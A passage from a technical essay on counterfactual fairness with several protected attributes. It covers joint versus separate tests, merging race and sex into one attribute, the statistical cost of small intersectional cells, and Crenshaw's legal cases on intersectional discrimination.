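score = U − 2R − 2S,

where R is 1 for members of a disadvantaged race, S is 1 for women, and U is the applicant's background. A woman of the disadvantaged race with U = 21 scores 17. The table shows what would have happened if her race, her sex or both had been different.

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
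| None | 17 | Reject |
| Race only | 19 | Reject |
| Sex only | 19 | Reject |
| Race and sex | 21 | Accept |

The college would have accepted a man of the other race with the same background. But if it tested race and sex separately, it would find that changing either one alone did not change the decision, and it might tell her that she had suffered no discrimination on either ground.

Changing the applicant's race adds 2 points to the score, changing sex adds 2, and changing both adds 4. The applicant is 3 points below the cut-off, so changing one attribute does not change the decision, but changing both does. The attributes do not interact in the score, because their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Their effects on the decision do not add up in this way because of the cut-off.

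If scores are whole numbers, women of the disadvantaged race who score 18 or 19 would be accepted after a single change. Those who score 16 or 17 would be accepted only after both. If the four scores were equally common, separate tests would find only half of the women who lost a place because of race and sex together. (An audit of real decisions has to count both groups.)

Testing the score instead of the decision would have exposed the problem, since each separate change moves the score by 2 points. But an auditor may have access only to decisions, or may ignore differences that small.

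### Joint fairness includes fairness for each attribute

A predictor that is counterfactually fair for race and sex together is also counterfactually fair for each separately. For a woman of the disadvantaged race, the joint requirement covers three counterparts: a woman of the other race, a man of her own race, and a man of the other race. The first comparison is the separate test for race and the second is the separate test for sex, because both start from the same record and the same evidence about U.

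If the causal model has an arrow from one protected attribute to another, a test that directly changes only the first may also change the second. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025), for example, treats marital status as a protected attribute that depends on sex, since there are more widows than widowers. The joint requirement still covers the resulting pair of values, so the implication holds if the predictor always gives the same answer for the same record.

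Changing every attribute at once does not fully test the joint requirement. A predictor could treat women of the disadvantaged race exactly like men of the other race but treat everyone else differently, and comparing only those two groups would not reveal this.

### When separate tests are enough

The college example shows that one person can pass both separate tests and fail the joint one. Under the following conditions, though, a predictor that passes all the separate tests must also pass the joint test.

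1. A person's background variables and sensitive attributes determine the prediction exactly.
2. The background variables are independent of the sensitive attributes.
3. Every combination of attribute values is possible.
4. No sensitive attribute causes another.
5. Everyone who could exist under the model passes the separate tests, not only the person who complained.

To see why, write f(R, S, u) for the prediction given to someone with race R, sex S and background u. Start with a woman of the disadvantaged race. She passes the race test, so

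f(1, 1, u) = f(0, 1, u).

The right-hand side is the prediction for a woman of the other race with the same background. Such a woman could exist, because every combination is possible and the background is independent of race and sex. She must pass the sex test, so

f(0, 1, u) = f(0, 0, u).

Together, the two equations give f(1, 1, u) = f(0, 0, u), which is the joint test for the original woman. The same argument works for more attributes, with one step for each.

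The argument requires that changing race and then sex produce the same counterpart as changing both at once. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives a formula that shows this for invertible equations, which let the analyst work out the background exactly from the record. The counterfactual record depends only on the new attribute values and the unchanged background, so the order of the changes cannot matter if no attribute affects another.

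In the college example, the intermediate person is a woman of the other race with U = 21. She scores 19 and is rejected, but she would score 21 if she were a man. The decision about her fails the sex test, so the college could not have passed both tests for everyone. The original applicant's tests did not reveal the unfairness because neither involved changing this woman's sex.

The intermediate person may be missing from the records, for example because a small dataset doesn't include every possible combination of attributes and background. An auditor who tests everyone in the records then misses some people who could exist under the model.

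The background variables might also depend on the attributes. For example, every woman of the disadvantaged race might have U = 20 or 21, while everyone else has U = 24 or more. These women score 16 or 17 and would stay below the cut-off if only their race or only their sex were changed. Everyone else would score at least 20 with any combination of race and sex, so testing the attributes separately changes no decisions. Yet all the women of the disadvantaged race would be accepted if both attributes were changed together.

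Some combinations of attributes may be impossible. Suppose every member of an ethnic minority follows one religion and everyone else follows another. Changing only ethnicity or only religion would produce a combination that nobody has. The 2017 definition covers only attainable values, so neither separate test has a valid counterpart, and any predictor passes both. Changing both attributes together gives a valid counterpart, so a joint test can show whether the predictor treats the two groups differently.

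An auditor can test impossible combinations of attributes, but the predictor's response to a record that could never exist may not mean much. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* changes attributes in every combination and uses rules of thumb to reduce unrealistic records, such as a married woman listed as a husband.

An arrow from one attribute to another raises a different problem. If sex affects marital status, changing sex in a test may also change marital status, but not the reverse. The tests are not separate in the sense the proof requires, and the analyst has to specify whether to hold marital status fixed when testing sex.

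### Small tolerances can add up

Auditors may ignore differences below a tolerance ε, as the training method of Russell and colleagues does. Ceragioli and Primiero's definition concerns one protected variable at a time and allows either identical probabilities in the actual and counterfactual cases or a difference below some threshold. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (2025) also includes a tolerance ε and requires its statistical test to hold for each sensitive attribute.

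If changing any one attribute moves anyone's prediction by at most ε, changing q attributes together can move it by up to qε, because the attributes can be changed one at a time in q steps of at most ε each. In the college example, a tolerance of 2 points for each of two attributes allows a difference of 4 points when both change. If a lender allows a difference of 3 percentage points for each of five attributes, the chance of getting a loan could differ by 15 points between two people with the same background who differ in all five.

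The joint difference reaches qε only when all the effects are as large as the tolerance permits and have the same sign. If being a woman lowered a score by 2 points and belonging to a certain race raised it by 2, changing both would leave the score unchanged. An auditor who wants to limit the joint difference to ε can allow ε/q for each attribute. This is safe but may reject predictors in which the attributes' effects cancel, so testing the combinations directly is more precise.

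The bound of qε also depends on testing everyone. Suppose a different college gives 10 extra points only to men of the advantaged race. For a woman of the disadvantaged race, changing either race or sex alone has no effect, but changing both adds 10 points, which makes this a true interaction. The separate tests would reveal the bonus if the auditor also applied them to men of her race or women of the other race.

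### Leaving an attribute out and holding it fixed

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) show in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* that a system can be individually fair for each of two attributes but not for the pair, which seems to contradict the claim that separate tests can be enough. They define individual fairness as giving the same output for records that differ only in the protected attribute, which is the attribute swap.

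The proof uses a hypothetical system that learns from 680 records. The two attributes are unnamed, and each has two values. The table shows how many people in each cell have a certain outcome, such as receiving a loan.

| | First attribute = 1 | First attribute = 2 | Either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attribute = 1 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 240 (75%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Second attribute = 2 | 180 of 240 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
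| Either value | 270 of 340 (79%) | 270 of 340 (79%) | 540 of 680 (79%) |

Ceragioli and Primiero study systems that can answer queries about partly described people. When a query mentions only one of two attributes, one such system gives a probability of 79 percent, whichever attribute it is and whatever its value. When a query mentions both, the probability is 90 percent for some people and 75 percent for others. Because each attribute looks harmless by itself, they warn that someone could make a system look fair by choosing which attributes count as protected.

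The apparent conflict comes from treating the other attribute differently. In their proof, each separate comparison leaves it out of the query and so averages over its values, whereas the separate tests in the previous argument hold it fixed. If the second attribute stays at 1, changing the first from 1 to 2 lowers the probability from 90 to 75 percent, so on complete records the system is not individually fair even for the first attribute alone.

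If the records are complete and the auditor tries every combination, passing every separate swap guarantees fairness for the pair. Each swap leaves all other data unchanged, so the auditor can change one attribute and then the other, and the output must stay the same at each step. The 2025 result is therefore a reason for caution about averages and incomplete records, but it does not show that a predictor can pass every separate counterfactual test and still fail a joint one.

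The example also reverses the pattern at the college, where the decision on the applicant changed only when both attributes were changed. Here, changing one attribute moves the probability by 15 percentage points, but changing both leaves it where it started, at 90 or 75 percent. An auditor who tested only the double change would find no difference for anyone.

Ceragioli and Primiero propose using a causal graph to decide when an attribute can be added to a query without changing the answer. Their rule requires that no direct arrow connect the attribute and the outcome in either direction, and that the other information in the query block every indirect path between them. If both attributes affect the outcome in the example, a correct graph has an arrow from each of them to the outcome, so the rule cannot establish fairness for either attribute, even though the averages are equal. An analyst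 who had only those averages would see no reason to draw the arrows, and would need to examine the cells or know the causes from another source.

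## Merging several attributes into one: the procedure and its computational cost

An analyst can apply a one-attribute method to race and sex together by first merging them into a single attribute. Each value of the merged attribute is a combination, or cell, such as non-white women. Merging takes little work, but each added attribute multiplies the number of cells, and many soon contain few people or none. A causal model fitted to such cells gives unreliable counterfactuals.

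### The procedure

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Álvarez and Ruggieri merged race and sex to test an imaginary admissions rule on the law school data. They started from the 2017 graph, in which race and sex each affect college grades and the entrance test score. They replaced the two attributes with one node and re-estimated the equations. The general procedure has six steps.

1. List the values of each sensitive attribute. Here race is white or non-white, and sex is male or female.
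2. Form every combination of these values, which gives four cells.
3. Remove the combinations that nobody could have.
4. Replace the attribute nodes with one merged node. Draw an arrow from it to every variable that any of the attributes affected, and an arrow into it from every other variable that affected any of them.
5. Refit every equation that used one of the attributes, with the merged attribute in its place.
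6. Generate each person's counterfactual for every other cell, using abduction, action and prediction as before.

In step 3, an analyst has to distinguish impossible cells, such as female husbands, from cells that are possible but empty. Rules of thumb can remove some impossible records, and *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* suggests that neural networks trained to generate data could produce more realistic records.

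A cell with no records should stay on the list if someone could belong to it. Duong and Conrad, in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, compare only the cells that appear in the data, because an empty cell has no acceptance rate. But the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness covers every value that the sensitive attribute can take, and a future applicant may belong to a cell that is empty in the existing data.

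Step 4 discards information about which attribute affects what. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) describes a hypothetical moving company that scores job applicants partly on how much weight they can lift. In the paper's model, sex affects lifting ability and race does not. Once race and sex are merged, the arrow to lifting ability starts from the combined attribute. The refitted equation then estimates a separate level of ability for each combination of race and sex, although sex alone would have been enough.

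### A category for every cell or a mark for one cell

A merged attribute can have a category for every combination of the original attributes' values. *A Deep Latent Factor Graph Clustering with Fairness-Utility Trade-off Perspective* (2025), which is about dividing the members of a network into fair clusters, uses a table with one column per combination, such as Asian men or white women. Each person has a 1 in the column for their own combination and a 0 in all the others.

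With this coding, merging only relabels a joint change. Suppose the equation for college grades (GPA) is

GPA = f(race, sex, e),

where e is the student's error term. If M is the merged attribute, the new equation is GPA = g(M, e), where g gives each cell the same result that f gave for that race and sex. Setting M to "white man" therefore puts the same numbers into the same calculation as setting race to white and sex to male. Every counterfactual stays the same, so a predictor is counterfactually fair for M exactly when it is fair for race and sex jointly.

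Refitting the equation can change the numbers, however. The earlier example used

GPA = 3.2 − 0.3R + 0.1S + e,

where R is 1 for non-white students and S is 1 for women. That equation has two effects for four cells. The merged equation has three, one for each cell other than white men, so it can capture an interaction between race and sex. An analyst who added an interaction to the original equation would get the same estimates without merging anything.

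The other coding is a yes/no variable for one combination of attributes. Álvarez and Ruggieri use it to define intersectional discrimination, with 1 for non-white women and 0 for everyone else. In the law school data, 43.8 percent of the students were women, 16.1 percent were non-white and 8.4 percent were both. The students coded 0 were therefore about 53 percent white men, 39 percent white women and 8 percent non-white men. Setting the variable to 0 moves a non-white woman into this mixture rather than into one particular group.

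The table shows the results for a non-white woman with a GPA of 3.4. The average for her cell is 3.0, so her error term is 0.4.

| Change | Average in the new group | Her counterfactual GPA |
|---|---|---|
| To a white man | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| To a white woman | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| To a non-white man | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Mark set to 0 | 3.21 | 3.61 |

The last row depends on how many people from each group answered the survey. If equal numbers of white men, white women and non-white men had answered, the pooled average would be 3.13 and her counterfactual GPA 3.53, even though race and sex would affect grades as before.

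The mark takes little computation because each equation needs only one effect and each marked person needs only one counterfactual, however many attributes go into the mark. But it makes the error terms wrong for other people. In this example, non-white men average 2.9, while the marked equation predicts 3.21 for them, so their average residual is −0.31. A Level 3 predictor trained on those residuals would treat an effect of race as a characteristic of the individual men. The mark can be used to investigate a complaint from one group, but it is a poor basis for training a predictor that has to be fair to everyone.

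### When the graph allows a merger

Merging some attributes into one node creates a cycle in the graph. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs whose nodes stand for groups of variables. An arrow runs from one group to another if any variable in the first has an arrow to any variable in the second. The standard framework, which the paper extends, allows a grouping only if the new graph has no cycles.

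Race and sex pass this test in the law school graph, because nothing in the graph causes either of them. Now suppose that sex affects occupation, and occupation affects marital status:

sex → occupation → marital status.

Merging sex with marital status gives

{sex, marital status} → occupation → {sex, marital status}.

These equations cannot be calculated in sequence, because occupation and the merged attribute depend on each other. The original graph had no such cycle, because sex came before occupation and marital status came after it.

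Merging creates a cycle exactly when a chain of arrows leads from one of the attributes to another through a variable outside the merged group. The original graph has no cycles, so any new one must pass through the merged node, leaving from one attribute and returning to another. A direct arrow between two of the attributes, such as the one from a mother's race to her child's, creates only a loop from the merged node to itself. This loop does not prevent changing both attributes together, because that change sets both values directly. But the merged graph can no longer show what would happen to the child's race if only the mother's were different.

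The simplest response to a cycle is to keep sex and marital status separate and set both at once in the original graph. This joint change is well defined even though the merged node is not. Setting marital status removes the arrow into it from occupation, and the analyst then computes occupation from the new sex. For a single woman, the counterfactual might be a married man whose occupation differs from hers because of the change in sex, and who stays married whatever that occupation is.

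This solution does not work with software that accepts only one attribute. In that case, the analyst could add occupation to the merged group, which removes the cycle and follows the rule of closure under ancestry, since occupation is a cause of marital status. But a Level 1 predictor could then no longer use occupation, and a list of 20 occupations would multiply the number of cells by 20. The analyst could instead merge only attributes that do not lead to one another through other variables, such as race and sex, and analyze marital status separately.

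Yvernes and colleagues give rules for reasoning directly with the circular graph. The rules identify when the effect of intervening on one group of variables can be computed from observational data, whichever detailed graph the grouped one represents. The only condition is that every cycle include at least one node with more than one variable, and the cycle above meets it because one of its nodes contains two. However, the rules concern how a whole population would respond to an intervention. Counterfactual fairness also requires each person's background variables, so someone still has to write down the detailed equations.

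### Counting cells, counterfactuals and effects

The number of cells is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. If a lender records sex with two values, race with five, religion with four, age in three bands, and disability as yes or no, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 240 cells.

Each person belongs to one cell and has a counterfactual in each of the other 239. An auditor comparing every pair of cells would make 240 × 239 / 2 = 28,680 comparisons. Every equation that gives each cell of the merged attribute a separate level needs 239 effects, measured from a baseline cell. Without interactions, an attribute with m values needs only m − 1 effects, so the total is 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11 per equation.

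The table adds the attributes one at a time. The last column shows how many people each cell would contain if the 21,790 people in the law school survey were divided evenly.

| Attributes so far | Cells | Pairs of cells | Effects per merged equation | Effects without interactions | People per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,895 |
| + race | 10 | 45 | 9 | 5 | 2,179 |
| + religion | 40 | 780 | 39 | 8 | 545 |
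| + age | 120 | 7,140 | 119 | 10 | 182 |
| + disability | 240 | 28,680 | 239 | 11 | 91 |

People are not spread evenly across the cells. Suppose three minorities each make up 10 percent of the population, and membership in each is independent of membership in the others. Only one person in a thousand belongs to all three, or about 22 people in a survey of this size. With five such minorities, the expected number is 0.2, and there is about an 80 percent chance that the survey contains nobody who belongs to all five, even though the average across the 32 cells is 681 people.

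In real datasets, merging just two or three attributes can already produce small cells. Duong and Conrad's version of the COMPAS records has six categories for race, two for sex and three for age, which makes 36 cells for 7,214 defendants, or an average of 200 each. Their bank customer data have 12 job categories and four marital status categories, giving 48 cells. Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Intersectional Divergence*, reduced race and sex to two values each, and the smallest of their four COMPAS cells had 759 of 9,049 people. Yang and colleagues used a smaller selection of Black and white defendants with earlier arrests. White women were the smallest cell, with 6 percent of the 4,162 records, or about 250 people, so the smallest cell in a dataset need not be the most disadvantaged one.

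### How small cells distort counterfactuals

If GPA varies within each cell with a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimated average for a cell of n people has a standard error of 0.4/√n, about 0.04 for 91 people and 0.09 for 22. A student's counterfactual grade depends on the average of the new cell and, through the residual, on the average of the student's own cell, so errors in both averages affect it. Everyone who moves into a rare cell gets the same error from that cell's average. Drawing more samples of the background variables does not reduce these errors, because they come from the estimated averages in the equation.

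The damage is worst for people in very small cells. If a student is alone in a cell, the cell's average is that student's own grade and the residual is zero. A Level 3 predictor would therefore treat the student as exactly average, whether brilliant or weak. In a cell of four, a quarter of whatever is distinctive about a student goes into the average and disappears from the residual. The merged equation has no estimate for an empty cell, so the analyst cannot generate counterfactuals in that cell or calculate a residual for a new applicant who belongs to it.

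An equation without interactions avoids this because it estimates its 11 effects from everyone in the data, but it puts any real interaction into the residuals. An analyst with small cells therefore chooses between noisy estimates and estimates that may be wrong in the same direction for a whole group.

Small cells can also make a fair predictor look unfair. Duong and Conrad note that summary measures such as the largest gap between subgroups come out too high when there are many small subgroups. Suppose every applicant to a lender has a 50% chance of acceptance, and the applicants are divided into 240 cells of 91 people. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 29 percentage points between the highest and lowest acceptance rates. With two groups of 10,895, the gap would be about half a percentage point.

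Their own illustration has this problem. An old man and a young woman receive a favorable outcome, while an old woman and a young man do not. Comparing the ages or the sexes separately gives a discrimination score of 0, but comparing the four cells gives the maximum score of 1. Duong and Conrad use this to show how much the two approaches can differ. But each cell contains only one person, so if four coin tosses had decided the outcomes, 14 of the 16 possible results would also have given the cells a score of 1.

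### Fewer features for the predictor

A Level 1 predictor cannot use descendants of any sensitive attribute, so adding an attribute can only reduce the number of usable features. Suppose there are 20 recorded features and each attribute affects 30 percent of them, independently of the other attributes. On average, 14 features remain after one attribute, about 10 after two and about three after five. Merging the attributes does not change this, because the merged node's descendants include the descendants of every attribute in it.

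*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) tested Level 1 predictors on student records. Removing a sensitive attribute and everything it influenced could drastically reduce performance, but the effect varied by dataset and attribute.

Predictors at Levels 2 and 3 can recover some of the lost information, but they need equations for the features that the attributes affect, and small cells make those equations unreliable.

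### Running time

Generating every counterfactual for 21,790 people in 240 cells produces about 5.2 million records. If the background variables remain uncertain given each person's record and the analyst draws 100 values per person, the computer has to make about 520 million predictions. It can reuse the 100 draws for every cell because abduction always starts from the same actual record. But it first has to estimate 239 effects per equation instead of 11, and a sampling method such as Markov chain Monte Carlo can converge slowly when many of those effects are estimated from little data.

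An auditor who only wants the largest gap does not need 28,680 comparisons. Duong and Conrad calculate each subgroup's rate once and subtract the lowest from the highest, and the same shortcut works for the 240 predictions about one person. It does not work for the symmetric method of Zuo and colleagues, which averages over all 240 versions of an applicant every time it makes a prediction.

Researchers have reported computing requirements mostly for simpler tests, which compare groups or swap attributes without a causal model. Dong and Quan's method calculates a neural network's attention matrix, a table of how features depend on one another, once for every category of the sensitive attribute and once for the actual data. A merged attribute with 240 categories would therefore require 241 calculations for each batch of training data. Germino and colleagues, who compare prediction errors across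 cells, found that running time grew exponentially with the number of attributes. An approximation cut running time by more than 30 percent, but adding one yes/no attribute doubles the number of cells, which more than cancels that reduction.

A computer can also search for the worst-treated group without checking every cell in turn. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) treats the search as an optimization problem. Even for simple groups, defined by attributes joined by "and", some searches failed to find the best answer within five minutes, though ten minutes was enough. On the largest dataset, which concerned employment, the method took about 1.3 hours to find a more biased subgroup. This is practical for an occasional audit, but would be much less so in a training procedure that had to repeat the search after every adjustment to the predictor.

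*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* shows how much harder it is to prove that a predictor is fair across many cells. The method counts how many clearly different scores a neural network gives one person as the sensitive attributes change. To check whether this count can exceed k, it must analyze k + 1 copies of the network at once, which soon becomes impossible as k grows. The researchers therefore used exact methods only to look for pairs of different scores, and random search to look for larger sets.

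For one network that predicted income, a four-hour search found an average of 2,245 records whose score changed when the sensitive attributes were changed. Only about four of these reached the maximum of 19 different scores. An auditor who checked a small random sample would probably have missed the worst cases.

The researchers suggest repeating the method for each combination of attributes. Five attributes form 26 sets of two or more, so at four hours each the searches would take 104 hours for a single network. Proving fairness would require only the run for all five attributes together, since joint fairness implies fairness for the smaller sets. The other runs would be useful mainly for finding which attributes caused a failure.

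### Coarser categories

The most common way to avoid small cells is to use fewer categories, such as white and non-white. Reducing each of the lender's five attributes to two values would cut the number of cells from 240 to 32. It would not help with the five attributes that each have a 10 percent minority, because they already have only two values.

Broad categories also hide differences between the people they combine, and leaving out an attribute altogether is the extreme case. On the COMPAS data, Germino and colleagues found almost no overall difference between racial groups in the size of a model's errors, but they did find one among women. An auditor who had dropped sex to get larger cells would have missed it.

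### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps all the cells but lets small ones borrow information from the rest. The analyst estimates each cell's level as a weighted average of the cell's own data and the prediction of an equation without interactions. In a standard version, the weight on the cell's own data is

n / (n + σ²/τ²),

where n is the number of people in the cell, σ is the spread of individuals within cells, and τ is the typical distance between a cell's true level and the simpler equation's prediction. If σ is 0.4 and τ is 0.1, then σ²/τ² is 16. A cell of 91 people gets a weight of 0.85 on its own data, a cell of 22 gets 0.58, and a cell of one gets 0.06. An empty cell simply takes the simpler equation's prediction.

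Partial pooling solves the problem of the lone student, whose residual is no longer zero. But it also shrinks the estimates of real interactions, especially in the smallest cells. Suppose the combined effect of several attributes lowers grades in a cell of 22 people by 0.2 more than the separate effects would. Partial pooling would capture about 0.12 of that on average. The remaining 0.08 would stay in the residuals and lower the students' predictions.

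### Limited interactions

Yang and colleagues keep the effects of each attribute and add effects for each pair, leaving out interactions among three or more. For the lender's five attributes, the pairs add 45 effects to the original 11, for a total of 56, compared with 239 in the merged equation. This also makes it possible to produce estimates for cells with nobody in them. In the example with five minorities, the rarest cell is probably empty, but about 218 people belong to any given two of the minorities, enough to estimate how those two interact.

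The saving depends on the assumption that three attributes have no joint effect beyond what the pairs capture. This assumption is attractive when data are sparse, but sparse data also make it hard to test. With only two attributes there is no saving, because main effects and a pairwise interaction already give every combination of values its own level.

Both partial pooling and limited interactions depend on knowing which cells share attribute values. Non-white women share a race with non-white men and a sex with white women, so estimates for non-white women can draw on data from both groups. Merging the attributes into 240 unrelated labels discards this information. An analyst who merges attributes to suit a one-attribute tool should therefore keep the original columns for estimating the equations.

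### One reference group

Yang and colleagues also reduce the number of counterfactuals by computing each person's record only as it would have been in a single reference cell. They use the most disadvantaged group as the reference cell and rank people by the resulting scores. With this method, the survey would need at most one counterfactual per person instead of 239.

The student with a residual of 0.4 would have a GPA of 3.4 if non-white women were the reference group and 3.6 if white men were. When equations simply add an error term, the choice of reference group raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. Yang and colleagues prove that the ranking is counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct. A change in someone's race or sex does not affect the ranking, because the procedure replaces both with the reference values, and only the error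 terms distinguish one person from another. The guarantee holds for new applicants only if the procedure converts their records in the same way before ranking them.

Using a reference group does little to solve the problem of small cells. To find a person's residual, the analyst still needs the average of that person's own cell, and in a cell of 22 people that average is as uncertain as before. An error in the reference cell's average does not change the ranking, because it shifts everyone equally.

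A reference group can also shorten an audit. If the predictor gives every possible person the same result as their counterpart in the reference cell, any two other cells must also agree, so the auditor needs only 239 comparisons for each set of background variables instead of 28,680. This shortcut requires the same conditions under which separate tests are enough, except that one attribute may cause another, because each comparison sets all the attributes at once. If the auditor ignores differences of up to ε from the reference cell, two other cells could differ by as much as 2ε.

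## What a merged attribute means and what it hides

Even with enough data to fill every cell, an analyst must decide what a counterfactual for a merged attribute means. For sex alone, "had she been a man" gives one alternative, but "had she not been a non-white woman" could mean a white woman, a non-white man or a white man, who may have very different prospects. Merging also makes it harder to tell which attribute caused a gap and to apply different rules to race and sex. Legal scholars have nevertheless made a strong case for looking at combinations, because courts that considered race and sex separately overlooked discrimination against Black women.

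### Whom the counterfactual describes

If a single yes/no attribute records whether someone is a non-white woman, the counterfactual depends on the mix of people marked "no" in the data. A different mix can reverse the result.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 72 points. At both of its branches, white men average 80, white women 74, non-white men 62 and non-white women 70. The branches differ only in their mix of customers. The table leaves out non-white women and shows how each branch's remaining customers divide among the other three groups.

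| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 50% | 10% |
| White women | 40% | 20% |
| Non-white men | 10% | 70% |
| Average score of the three groups | 75.8 | 66.2 |

Race and sex affect scores in the same way at both branches, but changing the merged mark can raise a score at one and lower it at the other. Take a non-white woman who scores 70 and gets no loan at either branch. Setting her mark to 0 raises her score to 75.8 at the first branch, so she seems to have lost the loan because she is a non-white woman, but lowers it to 66.2 at the second, where being a non-white woman seems to have helped her.

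The analyst could fix the weights in advance. Equal weights give a counterfactual score of 72, just enough for a loan. The answer no longer varies with the customers, but it depends on how much the analyst decides each comparison should count.

If the merged attribute has a category for every combination of race and sex, the non-white woman in the example has three comparisons. She would score 80 as a white man, 74 as a white woman and 62 as a non-white man. Courts face a similar choice of comparator. Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, cites the legal writer Monaghan, who suggests comparing a Black woman with any of the three. The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness is stricter, since it requires the prediction to stay the same in every comparison.

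### Which attribute produced the gap

Suppose non-white women average 4 points less than white men on some test. The table shows four ways this could happen.

| Cause of the gap | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 50 | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| Race and sex equally | 50 | 48 | 48 | 46 |
| The combination only | 50 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Race, partly offset by sex | 50 | 52 | 44 | 46 |

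The right remedy differs from row to row. If race alone is responsible, a school should look for something that holds back non-white students of both sexes. If only the combination matters, the school would find nothing wrong among the men. In the last row, the 4-point gap understates the effect of race, which is 6 points.

An analyst who keeps all four categories can tell the rows apart by checking the two middle columns. Software that compares only white men with non-white women hides the difference. A yes/no mark also hides it by averaging the first three columns into one number.

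Even with all four averages, an analyst may not be able to divide the gap into separate shares for race and sex. When only the combination of the two matters, changing a non-white woman's race removes the whole 4-point gap, and so does changing her sex. The two effects add up to 8 points, twice the gap. The analyst can report the effect of each change, but there is no single correct share for race.

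Which sensitive attribute causes a gap can also determine which law applies. Howard notes that the EU's anti-discrimination directives prohibit racial discrimination in housing but prohibit religious discrimination only in employment. If a landlord's scoring system treats members of one race and religion worse than everyone else, a gap for the merged attribute does not establish whether the directives cover that treatment.

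### Different rules for different attributes

An analyst may consider a causal path legitimate for one attribute but not for another. Yang and colleagues allow for this by letting the analyst treat a mediator as acceptable for sex but not for race, or the reverse.

Suppose a moving company ranks applicants partly by how many kilograms they can lift, and the causal model is

lifting = 60 − 20S − 10R + e,

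where S is 1 for women and R is 1 for non-white applicants. The company accepts the effect of sex because the job requires lifting. It rejects the effect of race because that comes from its own free training sessions, which it advertised only in white neighborhoods.

A non-white woman who can lift 40 kilograms has e = 10. To compare her with a white man, the analyst needs to decide which effects to remove from her lifting ability.

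| Effects the company accepts | Lifting ability in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Sex and race | 40 |
| Sex only | 50 |
| Neither | 70 |

The company's rule gives 50. But a merged attribute has only one arrow to lifting ability, which the analyst must accept or reject as a whole. Accepting it gives 40 and keeps the disadvantage that the company's advertising caused. Rejecting it gives 70 and also removes the effect of sex, which the company wanted to keep.

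The analyst can work around this by entering "white woman" in the lifting equation and "white man" in every other equation. This gives 50, but only because the labels still record race and sex separately. With a yes/no mark, the analyst could not write that instruction. Someone who doubts that a path can be legitimate for either attribute will not mind losing this flexibility, but an employer defending a job requirement probably will.

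### Differences within a category

Even a large cell for non-white women can combine groups whose differences cancel out. Suppose white women average 46 on the test, and non-white women come in equal numbers from two ethnic groups that average 40 and 52. Non-white women then also average 46, so the comparison shows no gap, even though one group is 6 points behind white women and the other is 6 points ahead. The counterfactual score for a white woman "as a non-white woman" is also 46 on average, which is not the average of either group.

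Researchers draw the line between privileged and unprivileged racial groups in different places. In the law school data, Germino and colleagues put everyone who is not white in the unprivileged category. In an American income survey, they put only Black and Hispanic people in that category and treat everyone else as privileged. An Asian American would therefore be unprivileged in the first dataset and privileged in the second.

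Their results also give a reason not to choose one combination of attributes in advance. In the COMPAS data, the overall figures hid a racial difference among women. In the income survey, the racial difference in a model's errors was larger among men than among women, so an analyst who marked only non-white women in every dataset would miss the larger difference there.

### Crenshaw's argument for looking at combinations

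The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" to describe discrimination that courts missed by treating race and sex separately. Her 1989 paper, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, begins with the case of five Black women who sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. When it later laid off workers by seniority, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job.

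The women argued that the seniority system continued the effects of past discrimination against Black women. The court told them to claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but "not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It then dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another lawsuit. The women said that joining the two would defeat the purpose of their own suit.

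The judges also feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and the cells of a merged attribute do multiply in much this way. Crenshaw replies that courts seem not to raise this objection when white men allege reverse discrimination. Their claims are often compound too, since a white man cannot prove race discrimination if the employer treats white women well, or sex discrimination if it treats Black men well. Crenshaw argues that courts overlook the combination because they take white men as the norm.

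Merging is one response to the General Motors case, but not a necessary one. The court looked at how the company had treated women as a whole, and its error was to average over race. A counterfactual test for race would check whether General Motors would have hired a Black woman who applied in 1963 had she been white. It might well have, since it was hiring white women, so a test that changes only race could have exposed the discrimination. Some cases do require changing both attributes, such as that of the college applicant who would have got in only if both her race and her sex had been different, but an analyst can change both without merging them.

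Crenshaw did not propose treating Black women as an entirely separate group either. She compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where a car from any direction, or several cars at once, can cause an accident. This analogy gave intersectionality its name. Black women sometimes suffer the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, and often both together. Sometimes they also suffer discrimination specifically as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

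A second case shows what can go wrong when a court considers only the combination. Moore, a Black woman, sued Hughes Helicopters over promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, the share of first-level supervisors in each group stayed within these ranges:

| Group | Share of supervisors |
|---|---|
| White men | 70.3 to 76.8% |
| Black men | 8.9 to 10.9% |
| White women | 1.8 to 3.3% |
| Black women | 0 to 2.2% |

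Few supervisors were women of either race, and Moore wanted to use the overall figures for men and women. The court refused because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black female, so it doubted that she could represent white women. She had to rely on figures for Black women alone. The court then reasoned that promoting just two Black women would have brought their share to the expected level, so the shortfall did not prove discrimination. This is an example of the small-cell problem, and the evidence that might have helped Moore was the data on white women.

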